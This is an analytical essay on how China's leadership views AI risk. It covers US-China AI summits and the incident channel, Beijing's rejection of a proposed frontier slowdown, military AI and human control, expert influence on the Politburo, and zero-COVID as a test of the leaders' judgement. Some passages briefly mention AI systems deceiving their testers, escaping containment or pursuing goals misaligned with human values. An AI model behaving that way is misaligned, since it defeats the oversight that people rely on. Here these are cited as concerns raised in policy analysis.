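Between November 2024 and November 2026, Chinese and American leaders reached some kind of understanding on AI at four meetings. None of these understandings required Beijing to give up a weapon, a chip or a model. They do show which points Xi will publicly endorse and which he leaves the Americans to announce on their own.

### Four meetings, two accounts of each

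| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | What it asked of Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control over the use of nuclear weapons | The same principle | To keep a power it had shown no wish to give up |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Possible guardrails; keeping powerful models from terrorists and other non-state actors | A government-to-government dialogue on AI | To attend talks |
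| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for SI incidents | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents | To attend talks and set up the channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No major military operation without a human involved | More communication on safety risks; AI always under human control | Nothing specific |

The first U.S.-China government talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, and the ministries that usually handle AI rules played a supporting part, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans sent officials from the National Security Council and the State Department who worked on AI safety and sensitive technology. The Chinese delegates also used the meeting to object to American chip controls. Geopolitechs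 concludes that Beijing treated the talks as another way to steady relations with Washington, much as it had treated climate talks.

Six months later, in Lima, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time the two countries' leaders had said so together, but it is weak evidence of what Xi thinks about AI. He commands China's armed forces and has strong reason to keep the decision to himself, so he could have agreed even if he thought AI posed little danger. The statement also doesn't cover other uses of AI in nuclear command. A human could keep the final decision while relying on software to detect incoming missiles. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS writes in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, that a complete ban on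 AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic and that both countries should consider AI's benefits there.

The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risk for two years, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry announced a new dialogue before the White House had formally done so. Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails with a competitor. Treasury Secretary Bessent was keener and spoke of "the two A.I. superpowers" sitting down together. Beijing lost nothing by accepting that description. Chinese state media and commentators later said that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times (2026) reports. China's agreement to the dialogue therefore doesn't show that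 its leaders fear AI, since leaders who cared only about prestige would have agreed as readily.

The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House gave the talks in September, does not indicate whether Beijing expects machines to surpass people. Trump dislikes the term "AI" and has proposed replacing it with "super intelligence", so his administration uses the phrase to mean AI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese text, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, uses "AI" throughout, as does the report by China's state news agency, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

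The incident channel is more interesting, because using it could hurt. Before the summit, economic officials had discussed early warnings and sharing information about AI risks, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* describes. An honest warning might mean telling China's main rival that a Chinese model had got loose, or that a Chinese network had a hole in it. Qi Haotian of Peking University, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, thinks such a channel should have a narrow job. Officials would not try to settle who was to blame. They would establish whether an anomaly was real, whether someone had faked it and whether it was spreading, and would exchange a few facts quickly:

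- when it happened and which sector it affected;
- how confident they were about who or what had caused it;
- any signs of faking;
- what they had done to contain it.

All this depends on China answering when the United States calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The first AI incident that embarrasses China's leaders will show how much they want the United States to know.

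The two accounts differ most over Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said on American television that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that Trump said he and Xi discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. The official Chinese version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. It doesn't mention military use, the new dialogue or the incident channel.

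Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into an agreement. Or Xi may have agreed but chosen not to publicize a military matter, or his drafters may have thought that "human control" covered it. By late November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Chinese scholars freely cite the Lima statement as something Xi agreed to. Until a Chinese official says that Xi also agreed in Shenzhen, Bessent's account is mainly evidence of what the US government wanted to announce.

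Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again, extending them to data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Xi met Trump anyway and asked for cooperation on AI safety. This is a small sign that he values the talks, though tariffs also gave him a reason to meet.

### Why turn down a slowdown?

China's best-known refusal came in September, when the Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier". Chinese leaders may have refused because they don't believe in the danger, because they don't trust the people proposing the remedy, or because they won't accept a freeze that leaves them behind, so the refusal alone doesn't show how they view the risk.

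A calculation with invented figures shows how hard it is to tell leaders who distrust the Americans from leaders who expect a slowdown to prevent little harm. Suppose a joint slowdown would spare China an expected loss of 100 from an AI disaster, but only if the Americans comply, and that China loses 30 in growth and power by slowing down whether they comply or not. Chinese leaders should then accept if they think the chance of American compliance is above 30 percent. At 20 percent they should refuse, even though the loss they fear is more than three times what they would lose by slowing down. Leaders who expected the slowdown to spare them only 10 would refuse even if they trusted the Americans completely.

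They had good reasons for distrust. Amodei wrote that he wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Few governments would join a plan that openly aimed to keep them permanently behind. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had already said in May that she supported sharing reports of safety incidents and methods for testing models. But she ruled out China's being "folded passively" into rules that Washington had written alone.

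China's wish not to freeze its lag is only a partial explanation. A country that is behind should welcome a limit on AI development that binds only the leader, since it can use the time to catch up. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) also reports that Chinese state media had claimed earlier in the year that the gap between Chinese and American models had "largely disappeared". If the leaders believed that, they would have expected a freeze to lock in near parity in models. But it would also have locked in China's disadvantage in chip supply, because Amodei wanted the export controls to stay. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told reporters that Beijing sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and won't put it at risk after years of narrowing the gap.

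Beijing has not publicly made the obvious counter-offer, to slow down if Washington lifted the chip controls. This is slight evidence that China's leaders don't believe in the danger, or at least don't think it's urgent. So is the Foreign Ministry's use of the word "fearmongering", which implies that the fear is exaggerated. On the other side, TC260 published its warnings about self-improving AI on the day the ministry replied. Gabriel Wagner, who follows Chinese AI safety policy, saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

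But Amodei runs a company and had no power to offer China anything. The American president called fears of extinction by AI a "hoax" within days of the essay. Beijing gave up nothing by rejecting an idea that Washington hadn't adopted, so the refusal should change our estimates very little. It is still some evidence that China's leaders didn't think a catastrophe was both likely and close. If they had, they would probably have treated even a bad proposal as an opening and asked what the American government was prepared to do.

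### A club for everyone else

The World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi launched in Shanghai in July, is good evidence of China's ambition. It started with 29 member countries and has taken money, diplomatic effort and some of Xi's time. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University told Zheng that China wants the rest of the world to adopt its models, which would create markets for its technology, and hopes for support from the poorer countries of the Global South. Paul Triolo thinks the real contest is over whose chips, models and cloud services those countries will use. He thinks China has the advantage because its products are cheaper and because Huawei and others have already built much of those countries' digital infrastructure.

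The organization is much weaker evidence about risk, since a government that wanted only customers and influence would also have set it up. Beijing recruited mainly among countries that don't build the most dangerous models, while anyone trying to restrain those models would start with the countries that do. But Beijing could hardly have recruited the United States. Trump told the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Chinese experts such as Cai also argue that it would be unfair for a few technological powers to govern AI by themselves.

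The organization could still become relevant to risk. If its members agreed to report serious incidents or let outsiders test powerful models, the rule would affect China more than nearly any other member, because China has such models. Beijing's willingness to accept inspection by its own organization would be much better evidence of how its leaders view AI risk than its willingness to found the organization.

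### "Intelligentized" warfare

Chinese military writers describe modern war as passing through stages. Armies first mechanized, then became "informatized" as they linked sensors, weapons and headquarters through networks. In the next stage, "intelligentized" (智能化) warfare, they use AI to pick out targets, advise commanders and steer weapons. Qi writes that Xi has repeatedly told the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to speed up this change. The PLA is due to complete basic modernization by 2035 and to be "world-class" by mid-century. The Party set both deadlines in 2017, so they don't reflect anyone's forecast of AGI.

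Qi's essay is the fullest recent Chinese account of how military AI could go wrong, and he sees the danger growing with the level of command. In individual weapons and units, AI mostly improves speed and accuracy, and accidents tend to stay local. The danger is greater at the campaign level, where AI recommendations could come faster than commanders can keep up with, or "seduce" them into turning an isolated incident into a battle. The gravest risk is nuclear. If AI helped one side find the other's hidden missiles, the weaker side might fear losing them and be tempted to fire first. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, so a Chinese strategist has particular reason to consider this risk.

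He also thinks the problem is worse than an ordinary security dilemma, in which two states that only want to be safe frighten each other into arming. Here both want to gain an advantage from the technology. He expects neither to risk looking weak, and warns that they could "win the race but lose security".

Qi is a civilian academic, and PLA authors don't all agree about human control. In 2017 the American specialist Elsa Kania reported that some of them expected a battlefield "singularity", when people could no longer keep up with combat and would have to leave more decisions to machines. But when Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI in 2024, he found that many defence specialists thought AI systems were not trustworthy enough for war. An officer could easily hold both views, expecting machines to take over more of the fighting and dreading the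 result.

"Loss of control" in this literature usually means a war that escalates beyond what anyone intended. Qi hardly discusses the separate danger of an AI system pursuing its own goals. A leadership could therefore take everything he says seriously without having thought about superintelligence at all. It could also fear superintelligence and still buy target-recognition software for its drones, since few people expect that kind of software to escape human control.

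### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

At UN talks in Geneva in April 2018, Chinese diplomats said they supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. They also submitted a paper defining such a weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of target, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Few militaries would want a weapon like that. A ban based on this definition would not cover weapons they might buy, such as a drone that chose its own targets but could be switched off.

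China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, went further in July 2023, telling the Security Council that the world must ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur". Taken literally, that would also forbid the drone. But a phrase in a speech doesn't replace a definition in a negotiating paper, which governments usually word much more carefully.

Qi compares Chinese policy with a Pentagon directive that requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before anyone develops them and again before troops receive them. He describes the Chinese approach as similar and "somewhat more explicitly regulatory", but his examples are papers in which China asks all countries to be prudent and responsible. China has published no comparable instruction to its own forces. It may have a secret one, since the PLA publishes far less about itself than the Pentagon does.

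A promise of human control over weapons is easy to make and nearly impossible to check, because outsiders can see very little. Satellites can count drones on an airfield, and parades show what Beijing wants people to admire, but neither reveals whether a drone's software requires human permission before it fires. Even inspecting the code might not settle the matter, because an officer who approves a target chosen by a machine is "involved", in Bessent's sense, whether he has eight seconds to decide or an hour and a second source.

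China's visible military conduct mostly shows how its leaders see AI's strategic stakes. They evidently think AI will matter a great deal in war, and they don't intend to fall behind. Their conduct shows almost nothing about how powerful they expect AI to become.

### Promising signals, or cheap ones?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that campaigns against building superintelligence, sees hopeful signs in what Chinese officials and scientists have said. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, its three-page memo from July 2026, argues that China has signalled its willingness to work on global AI governance since at least 2017. The memo cites Xi's agreement with Biden and his July 2026 warning about loss of control. It also quotes Ding Xuexiang, who at Davos criticized "reckless competition among countries" and compared AI to a "gray rhino",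 meaning an obvious danger that people ignore.

The collection is useful because it shows that an official Chinese speech could raise the loss of control over AI as early as 2023. In the same speech to the Security Council that year, Zhang Jun compared AI to a "runaway wild horse" and said people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". TC260 wrote about AI escaping control a year later, and Xi spoke about it in public three years later. Beijing therefore did not invent the idea for the 2026 summits.

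The memo is less persuasive as evidence of how frightened the government is. Its most alarming passages come from scientists. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who appears in several entries, warned of human extinction and said that a superintelligence might see people as people see ants. The officials MIRI quotes speak of control, rules and cooperation, and none mentions extinction. Someone reading the list quickly may attribute the scientists' beliefs to the officials. Nearly all the official statements were addressed to foreigners, and several repeat one another.

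Sceptics reply that governments risk nothing by making such statements, and one of the memo's entries supports them. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, some thirty governments, including those of China and the United States, agreed that AI's risks call for international cooperation. Three years later, the American president rejects global rules on AI, and his country has faced no visible consequences for having signed. Since the American signature predicted little about American policy, China's signature is weak evidence too.

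Still, the sceptical argument shows only that the statements are weak evidence of fear, which doesn't make them evidence of indifference. Beijing has held roughly the same position since 2023, through two American presidents and several rounds of chip controls. A government that thought the whole subject was an American trick could have dropped it. But Washington's opposition makes the position easy to keep. Xi can call for international safeguards knowing that Trump will refuse them, and no American government has yet tested him by agreeing.

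## Does expert knowledge of AI risk reach the top leaders?

The scientists in MIRI's memo are more alarmed than the officials, and some of these scientists advise the government. China's leaders could therefore have heard the case for catastrophic risk from people they trust. Whether they did, and in what form, depends on how expert views are relayed from universities to the Politburo.

### Who is giving the warnings?

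Four of the best-known voices are below. The details come mostly from *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Those on Zhou come from Logogram's newsletter post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*

| Expert | Position | Tie to the government | View of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Computer scientist at Tsinghua University, winner of the Turing Award | Xi wrote him a public letter of praise | AI could eliminate people if they do nothing |
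| Xue Lan | Technology policy scholar at Tsinghua | Advises the State Council; chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance | People could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI |
| Zeng Yi | Researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Sits on the same committee | Nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory | The state backs his laboratory | Safety work lags behind work on capabilities |

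Yao is the bluntest. He told the Shanghai AI conference in July 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zhou proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should improve at the same rate, so that a line plotting one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. He is spending money on what he recommends, and his laboratory does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Logogram is less impressed by some of the results, such as a model that Zhou presents as safe by design but whose training looks fairly standard.

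These warnings are probably not a show for foreigners. Logogram points out that the scientists made many of them in Chinese, to Chinese audiences, without promoting them abroad. The scientists may have other motives, such as wanting to belong to an international class of far-sighted experts. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, who said in 2022 that people had already lost control of quite rudimentary AI, is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security.

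### Ways into the Politburo's reading and meetings

Experts can reach the top leaders most directly by lecturing at a Politburo study session. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, gave the lecture on AI in October 2018. Three years later he co-wrote a paper on the risks of AGI. It described how an AGI might improve itself until it far surpassed people, and concluded that the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, treats the paper as an early sign that well-connected scientists were thinking about catastrophe. But Gao wrote it after the lecture, and the published summary of the session mentions only "potential" risks, so we don't know whether he discussed catastrophe with the Politburo.

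Advisory committees reach the top leaders less directly. Members of Xue's committee write principles for a ministry, and the ministry decides what to pass on to its superiors. Universities, think tanks and state news agencies also write internal reports (内参) for officials, and a senior leader may add instructions in the margin. Scholars can be franker in these reports than in a newspaper. Outsiders rarely see the reports, so they can't tell whether one about losing control of AI has ever reached Xi.

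Correspondence with leaders is occasionally made public, as when Xi replied to a letter from Yao in June 2024. By then Yao had co-written a paper warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction, so that view evidently hadn't made him politically unwelcome. But Xi praised his scientific work, not his opinions about AI risk.

Company founders can also reach the top leaders, sometimes more quickly. Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang.

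### Following one idea upwards

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes a "policy funnel" with four layers through which ideas become rules. First, something happens in the world, such as the release of ChatGPT. Xi's priorities and Party ideology then determine what sort of problem it is. Scholars, journalists and companies argue about what to do, and ministries turn some of their ideas into rules. In practice, proposals move back and forth between the layers.

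The protections for delivery couriers in the 2022 rule on algorithms are the clearest case of academic research changing Chinese rules quickly. Sheehan (2024) reports in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that Chinese sociologists had studied how the apps' algorithms put couriers in danger. A magazine article built on their research went viral in 2020, and within a year of the outcry regulators had drafted provisions on pay and rest. No Politburo member needed to have read the research for this to happen, so the case doesn't show that research reaches the top. Sheehan finds that Xi and the other top leaders were not the key players in writing these rules.

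For catastrophic risk, the best idea to trace from experts to top leaders is "human control". Xue's committee included it in its ethical norms two years before Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. Sheehan writes that Xi echoed the committee's wording, turning human control into a principle endorsed by the top leadership.

The phrase could also have come from the Foreign Ministry, which published Xi's initiative and whose diplomats had been discussing human control of weapons in Geneva since at least 2018. Experts also borrow phrases from leaders, and can later look like the source. In 2019 the same committee said that AI should be safe (or secure) and controllable, a formula Xi had used at the Politburo session eight months earlier. The match is therefore fairly good evidence that the experts' idea reached the people who draft texts for Xi, but weaker evidence that Xi has heard the reasoning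 behind it.

Experts may also supply the language leaders use about AI risk, while other factors determine when leaders want to use it. Singer and Sheehan find that Chinese AI policy has moved back and forth between control and growth, depending on how leaders see China's economy and technological position.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025 these experts gained their own organization, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched alongside an international AI summit in Paris. Yao, Xue and Zeng helped build it, along with Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now runs the security centre at Tsinghua. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research institutes under the industry ministry. Its listed address and telephone number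 are at Tsinghua.

Fu called CnAISDA China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had founded, and MIRI calls it "China's own AI safety institute". These descriptions overstate its capacity. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, and it tests models. Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research team or budget at CnAISDA as of June 2025. It represents China in talks abroad, and its website appeared to exist only in English. It also advises the government, but it has no evident power over companies and doesn't test models itself, though several of its members do.

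Fu said that the association had government support but didn't name the office that gave it. Singer and colleagues think it may have been the planning commission, and that the support probably came mainly from a wish to take part in international discussions. That explanation fits well with the association's outward focus and its lack of power to regulate anyone. Its name also changes with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

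The association may still help its founders at home, because officials have more reason to consult people who represent the country. In April 2025, Xi called for early warning and emergency response in remarks to the Politburo, which Singer and colleagues suggest could be a sign of the group's influence. This is possible, since the association was two months old by then. But DeepSeek's success, a month before the association was founded, had also given the leaders a reason to think about what Chinese models might do.

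### What *People's Daily* let Zeng Yi say

On 9 January 2026 *People's Daily* published an exchange between Zeng and Peng Fei, one of its commentators, about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. A conversation between two named people isn't a statement of the Party's position, even when one of them is a commentator. The English excerpts in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) also carry a disclaimer.

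Zeng's argument was still remarkably strong for the Party's main newspaper. He said the current method of teaching models human values, by rewarding answers people prefer, would probably fail with superintelligence. If its goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could turn the difference into a catastrophe. He wanted safety to come first, and thought it "better to slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible mistake.

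So editors at *People's Daily* did not consider slowing down for safety off limits. The way Zeng made his argument probably helped. He praised Xi's governance initiative, called for an international institution, and said that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent recklessness. Those countries include China, but a Chinese reader could easily think first of America. In the English excerpts, he did not criticize any Chinese company or ministry.

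Eight months later, after Amodei's essay, the tone in state media was very different. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the nationalist *Global Times*, quoted Chinese experts who said that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, 2026, written with Matt Sheehan) finds that the official attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei had described China and only lightly about slowing down. Zeng's article supports that reading, but the leaders needn't have agreed with him to let it appear. They could have been indifferent and tolerated the article because it made China look responsible and contained no specific demands of China.

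### What gets lost on the way up

Autocrats often receive poor information because the people who report to them depend on them for promotion. Jeremy Wallace, a political scientist, argues in *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts* (2022) that after Mao's death China's leaders judged local officials by a few numbers, above all economic growth. Officials tried to improve those numbers, sometimes by falsifying them, and neglected problems that weren't measured, such as pollution. In earlier work, Wallace found that provinces' reported economic growth exceeded the growth in their electricity use by a wider margin in years when their leadership changed.

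AI policy has a similar imbalance. The AI+ plan sets numerical targets for adoption, so provinces have strong reason to report that adoption is going well. It sets no comparable target for finding dangerous behaviour in models, and an official who reported such behaviour would mainly create trouble for a local company.

A technical briefing should suffer less from this, because a professor who explains why a model might deceive its testers isn't reporting on his own performance, and the leaders' staff can check what he says against foreign research. The general argument that AI poses a catastrophic risk therefore has a good chance of reaching the leaders more or less intact. News about a particular Chinese model is more prone to distortion, because the laboratory that built it would be reporting on itself. The leaders could be well informed about loss of control in theory and still learn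 late that a Chinese system had escaped.

Briefings can also lose their content when they are simplified. When officials from the CAC first met companies to discuss their algorithms, they reportedly understood so little technical detail that the companies used metaphors instead. The experts' own work isn't always clear either. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was one of Gao's co-authors on the 2021 paper, and Logogram finds parts of it confused. In one passage the authors propose a way of giving AGI human values, and in the next they say doing so would be extremely difficult.

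Restrictions on public debate remove another check. Wang reports that censors have deleted articles about whether China is becoming an "AI island" cut off from the rest of the world. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticized state surveillance and a planned national internet identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Lao was criticizing something the government was doing, unlike Zeng, who could warn about a machine that nobody has built yet. A scientist who thought a state-backed laboratory was being reckless this year would be closer to Lao's position.

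Public statements may therefore understate how worried the experts are. Zhuang reports that some influential members of China's AI policy community have said in conversation that they are increasingly concerned about the most advanced models and interested in slowing development. (People who talk to foreign researchers may also adjust what they say to the listener.)

The experts also compete with powerful rivals for the leaders' attention. Three days after Chen Yixin's essay, China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that he had called for a comprehensive system against AI risks to be created quickly. He has an intelligence service to pursue this, and most of the risks he listed come from hostile people. The planning and industry ministries have budgets and targets that depend on AI spreading quickly, while CnAISDA has neither.

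Experts who warn about AI risk also have little public support. By contrast, Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes a fear of losing work to AI that extends from ordinary people to policy experts and, as far as outsiders can tell, to senior officials, who also worry about the public's anxiety. Leaders who want to avoid unrest have to take an interest in that fear, but they can ignore a professor's warning about superintelligence for years without provoking protests.

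### Hearing the argument and accepting it

Gao Wen, the scientist who had lectured the Politburo, is now a member of a national committee that advises on AI strategy. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, he said "Development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that would hold AI back "because of one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He argued that regulation should make AI trustworthy.

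Gao knows the case for catastrophe, having helped to write a version of it. He needn't have changed his mind, because in 2024 he described AGI as a distant possibility, and someone can think that AGI would be catastrophic without precautions and also that there is plenty of time to take them. (He also runs a large AI laboratory, which restrictions might hurt.)

The experts' access is good evidence that China's leaders could have known the main arguments about loss of control for several years, so simple ignorance is unlikely to explain how they handle the risk. But it is weak evidence that the arguments persuaded them, because the leaders could also hear from people like Gao, who understands the danger and thinks dealing with it can wait.

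## Do domestic policy choices show how well the leaders reason about strategy?

Some observers judge how China's leaders think about AI from policies that have little to do with AI. In late 2021 the American blogger Noah Smith argued in *What if Xi Jinping isn't that competent?* that Xi wasn't a very competent leader. When he later reposted the essay, he wrote that zero-COVID, diplomatic blunders and a property crash had made this view close to conventional wisdom. Cai Xia, who once taught at the Communist Party's school for officials, extended the argument to foreign policy in *The Weakness of Xi Jinping* (2022). The Indian research centre CCAS quotes her warning that Xi might do something "catastrophically ill advised, such as attack Taiwan".

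The argument is stronger than it may sound when applied to AI. Xi Jinping has the final say on AI, as he did on lockdowns, and he relies on many of the same colleagues and the same reports from lower-level officials. Domestic policy should also be easier to judge than AI, because the leaders have decades of experience with it and see the results around them. If they misjudged their own economy, they are unlikely to do better with a technology that nobody fully understands and a rival that keeps secrets.

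Electric cars suggest the opposite conclusion. Beijing began large-scale support for research on them in 2001, when there was hardly a market, and by 2024 China made 70 percent of the world's electric vehicles, according to American Security Project's *Charging Ahead* (2025). The argument is that leaders who can back a technology for twenty years have probably thought just as far ahead about AI, so their calm about AGI is a considered bet. Chinese policymakers themselves appear convinced that they have found "a superior model that delivers results", according to *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026), a study for the US Chamber of Commerce.

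Both arguments use the results of a policy to measure the thinking behind it. Results depend partly on luck, so we also need to know what the leaders knew at the time, what they wanted and who made the decision.

### Zero-COVID and the nine lost months

From January 2020 to December 2022, China tried to eliminate every outbreak of COVID-19 with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. This worked well for two years. Then the much more infectious Omicron variant appeared, and many of China's medical experts began to doubt that the policy could last.

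China's leaders had good advice on how to end zero-COVID. In the winter of 2021–22 the State Council appointed a committee of experts to review the controls, the Nepali news site Setopati reports. The experts submitted a detailed reopening strategy in March 2022, according to *Ignoring experts, China's sudden zero-COVID exit cost lives* (2023), an Associated Press investigation based on internal documents and more than 20 interviews. But Shanghai had an outbreak that month, Xi locked the city down, and the experts stopped discussing an exit in public. In May the head of the World Health Organization called the policy unsustainable. Beijing told him to refrain from "irresponsible remarks", according to Asia Society's *China's Political-Economy, Foreign and Security Policy*.

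Little then changed until the Party Congress in October. Afterwards, Zhong Nanshan, the doctor who had helped raise the alarm about the first outbreak in Wuhan, wrote to Xi urging a gradual reopening. On 10 November Xi ordered adjustments but insisted that zero-COVID remained in force, which left local governments unsure whether to lock down or open up. Protests spread in late November after a deadly apartment fire in Xinjiang, and on 7 December the government dropped almost all the controls. A former official at China's disease control centre told Associated Press that "even three days’ notice would have been good".

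Reuters' *How China's new No.2 hastened the end of Xi's zero-COVID policy* gives the leaders slightly more credit. According to its sources, officials had been quietly planning a gradual reopening, with a return to normal in March 2023, but the leaders abandoned that timetable after Li Qiang, the incoming premier, pushed officials to start early because of the protests and the damage to the economy.

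About nine in ten people caught the virus within weeks. The government reported about 81,000 hospital deaths up to the end of January. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews four national estimates of excess deaths, which range from 0.71 million to 1.87 million. The estimates are based on a household survey, obituaries and internet searches because the researchers had no national death records, so the true number is very uncertain. Modelling at the University of Hong Kong suggests that better vaccination and stocks of antiviral drugs could have prevented 200,000 to 300,000 deaths.

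Whether the policy failed depends partly on whether one counts deaths from January 2020 or only those after reopening in December 2022. The study with the lowest estimate, *Inferring China’s excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, also finds that 1.48 million fewer people than normal died between January 2020 and November 2022. Subtracting the deaths after reopening leaves about 767,000 lives saved.

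The leaders' actions between March and December are better evidence of their reasoning than the death toll. They had an exit plan, and a modelling study published in May had projected 1.55 million deaths in six months of reopening and described how to reopen more safely. Yet when the controls ended, many older people were still unvaccinated, pharmacies lacked antivirals and hospitals were short of staff.

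### What if the leaders wanted something else?

An article in China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, attributes the poor preparation for reopening mainly to the leaders' desire for a successful Party Congress. A party that puts its own survival first might rationally postpone a risky reopening until after its most important meeting in a decade, even if the delay harmed the country. Judging the policy by economic growth or lives saved would then mean judging the leaders by goals they had ranked lower.

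This defence can excuse almost any blunder, because an outsider can usually think of some goal that the blunder served. This is the identification problem again. A better test is whether the leaders passed up an option that would have served all their plausible goals better than the one they chose.

By that test, the failure to vaccinate more old people was a mistake. Vaccination would have saved lives, made reopening less disruptive and spared the Party embarrassment. It need not have disrupted the Congress, although officials may have feared that openly preparing to reopen would look like doubting Xi's policy. The refusal to approve foreign vaccines is harder to judge. It probably led to more deaths, but the leaders may have cared a good deal about not depending on Western companies.

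The vaccination failure is relevant to AI because experts warned the leaders, who still failed to prepare for an emergency that official policy was supposed to prevent. We don't know whether Xi considered a vaccination drive and decided against it, which would be poor judgement on his part, or whether nobody pressed him, which would mean that people around him were afraid to speak. Either problem could also leave the leaders unprepared for an emergency involving AI.

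### The technology crackdown

In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the initial public offering of Ant Group, a financial technology company, 48 hours before it was due to take place. It would have been the largest in history. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticized China's financial regulation in a speech the month before. The market regulator later fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and in July 2021 the CAC opened an investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it listed in New York. The government also wrecked the for-profit tutoring industry, which had been worth tens of billions of dollars.

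In the crackdown, the authorities were pursuing lenders, shops and taxi apps, and they didn't need a view on AGI to do so. Some writers have still treated it as evidence about AI. The LessWrong post *The AGI race between the US and China doesn't exist*, for example, cites Ma's temporary disappearance as a "cautionary tale" for Chinese technology executives. The disappearance may well have made founders more careful.

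The legal scholar Angela Zhang gives the most detailed explanation of the campaign in *Agility Over Stability* (2022). China's top leaders are generalists who cannot follow every industry, so they delegate to specialized agencies. While the leaders were promoting innovation, the agencies avoided strict enforcement that might slow growth, and the companies lobbied to keep enforcement lax. Censorship muffled public complaints. By the time the leaders understood how much anger and financial risk had built up, they saw a crisis and demanded action. The agencies then competed to be tough, with no independent courts to restrain them.

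On this account, the leaders knew too little for years and then overreacted. Their aims are less obvious. Angela Zhang found in 2022 that the state had gained more power over finance and data, more leverage to push companies towards advanced technology, and a way to steer them off foreign stock markets. She also found that couriers and small merchants had gained bargaining power. If those were the leaders' aims, the fall in share prices might have seemed acceptable to them.

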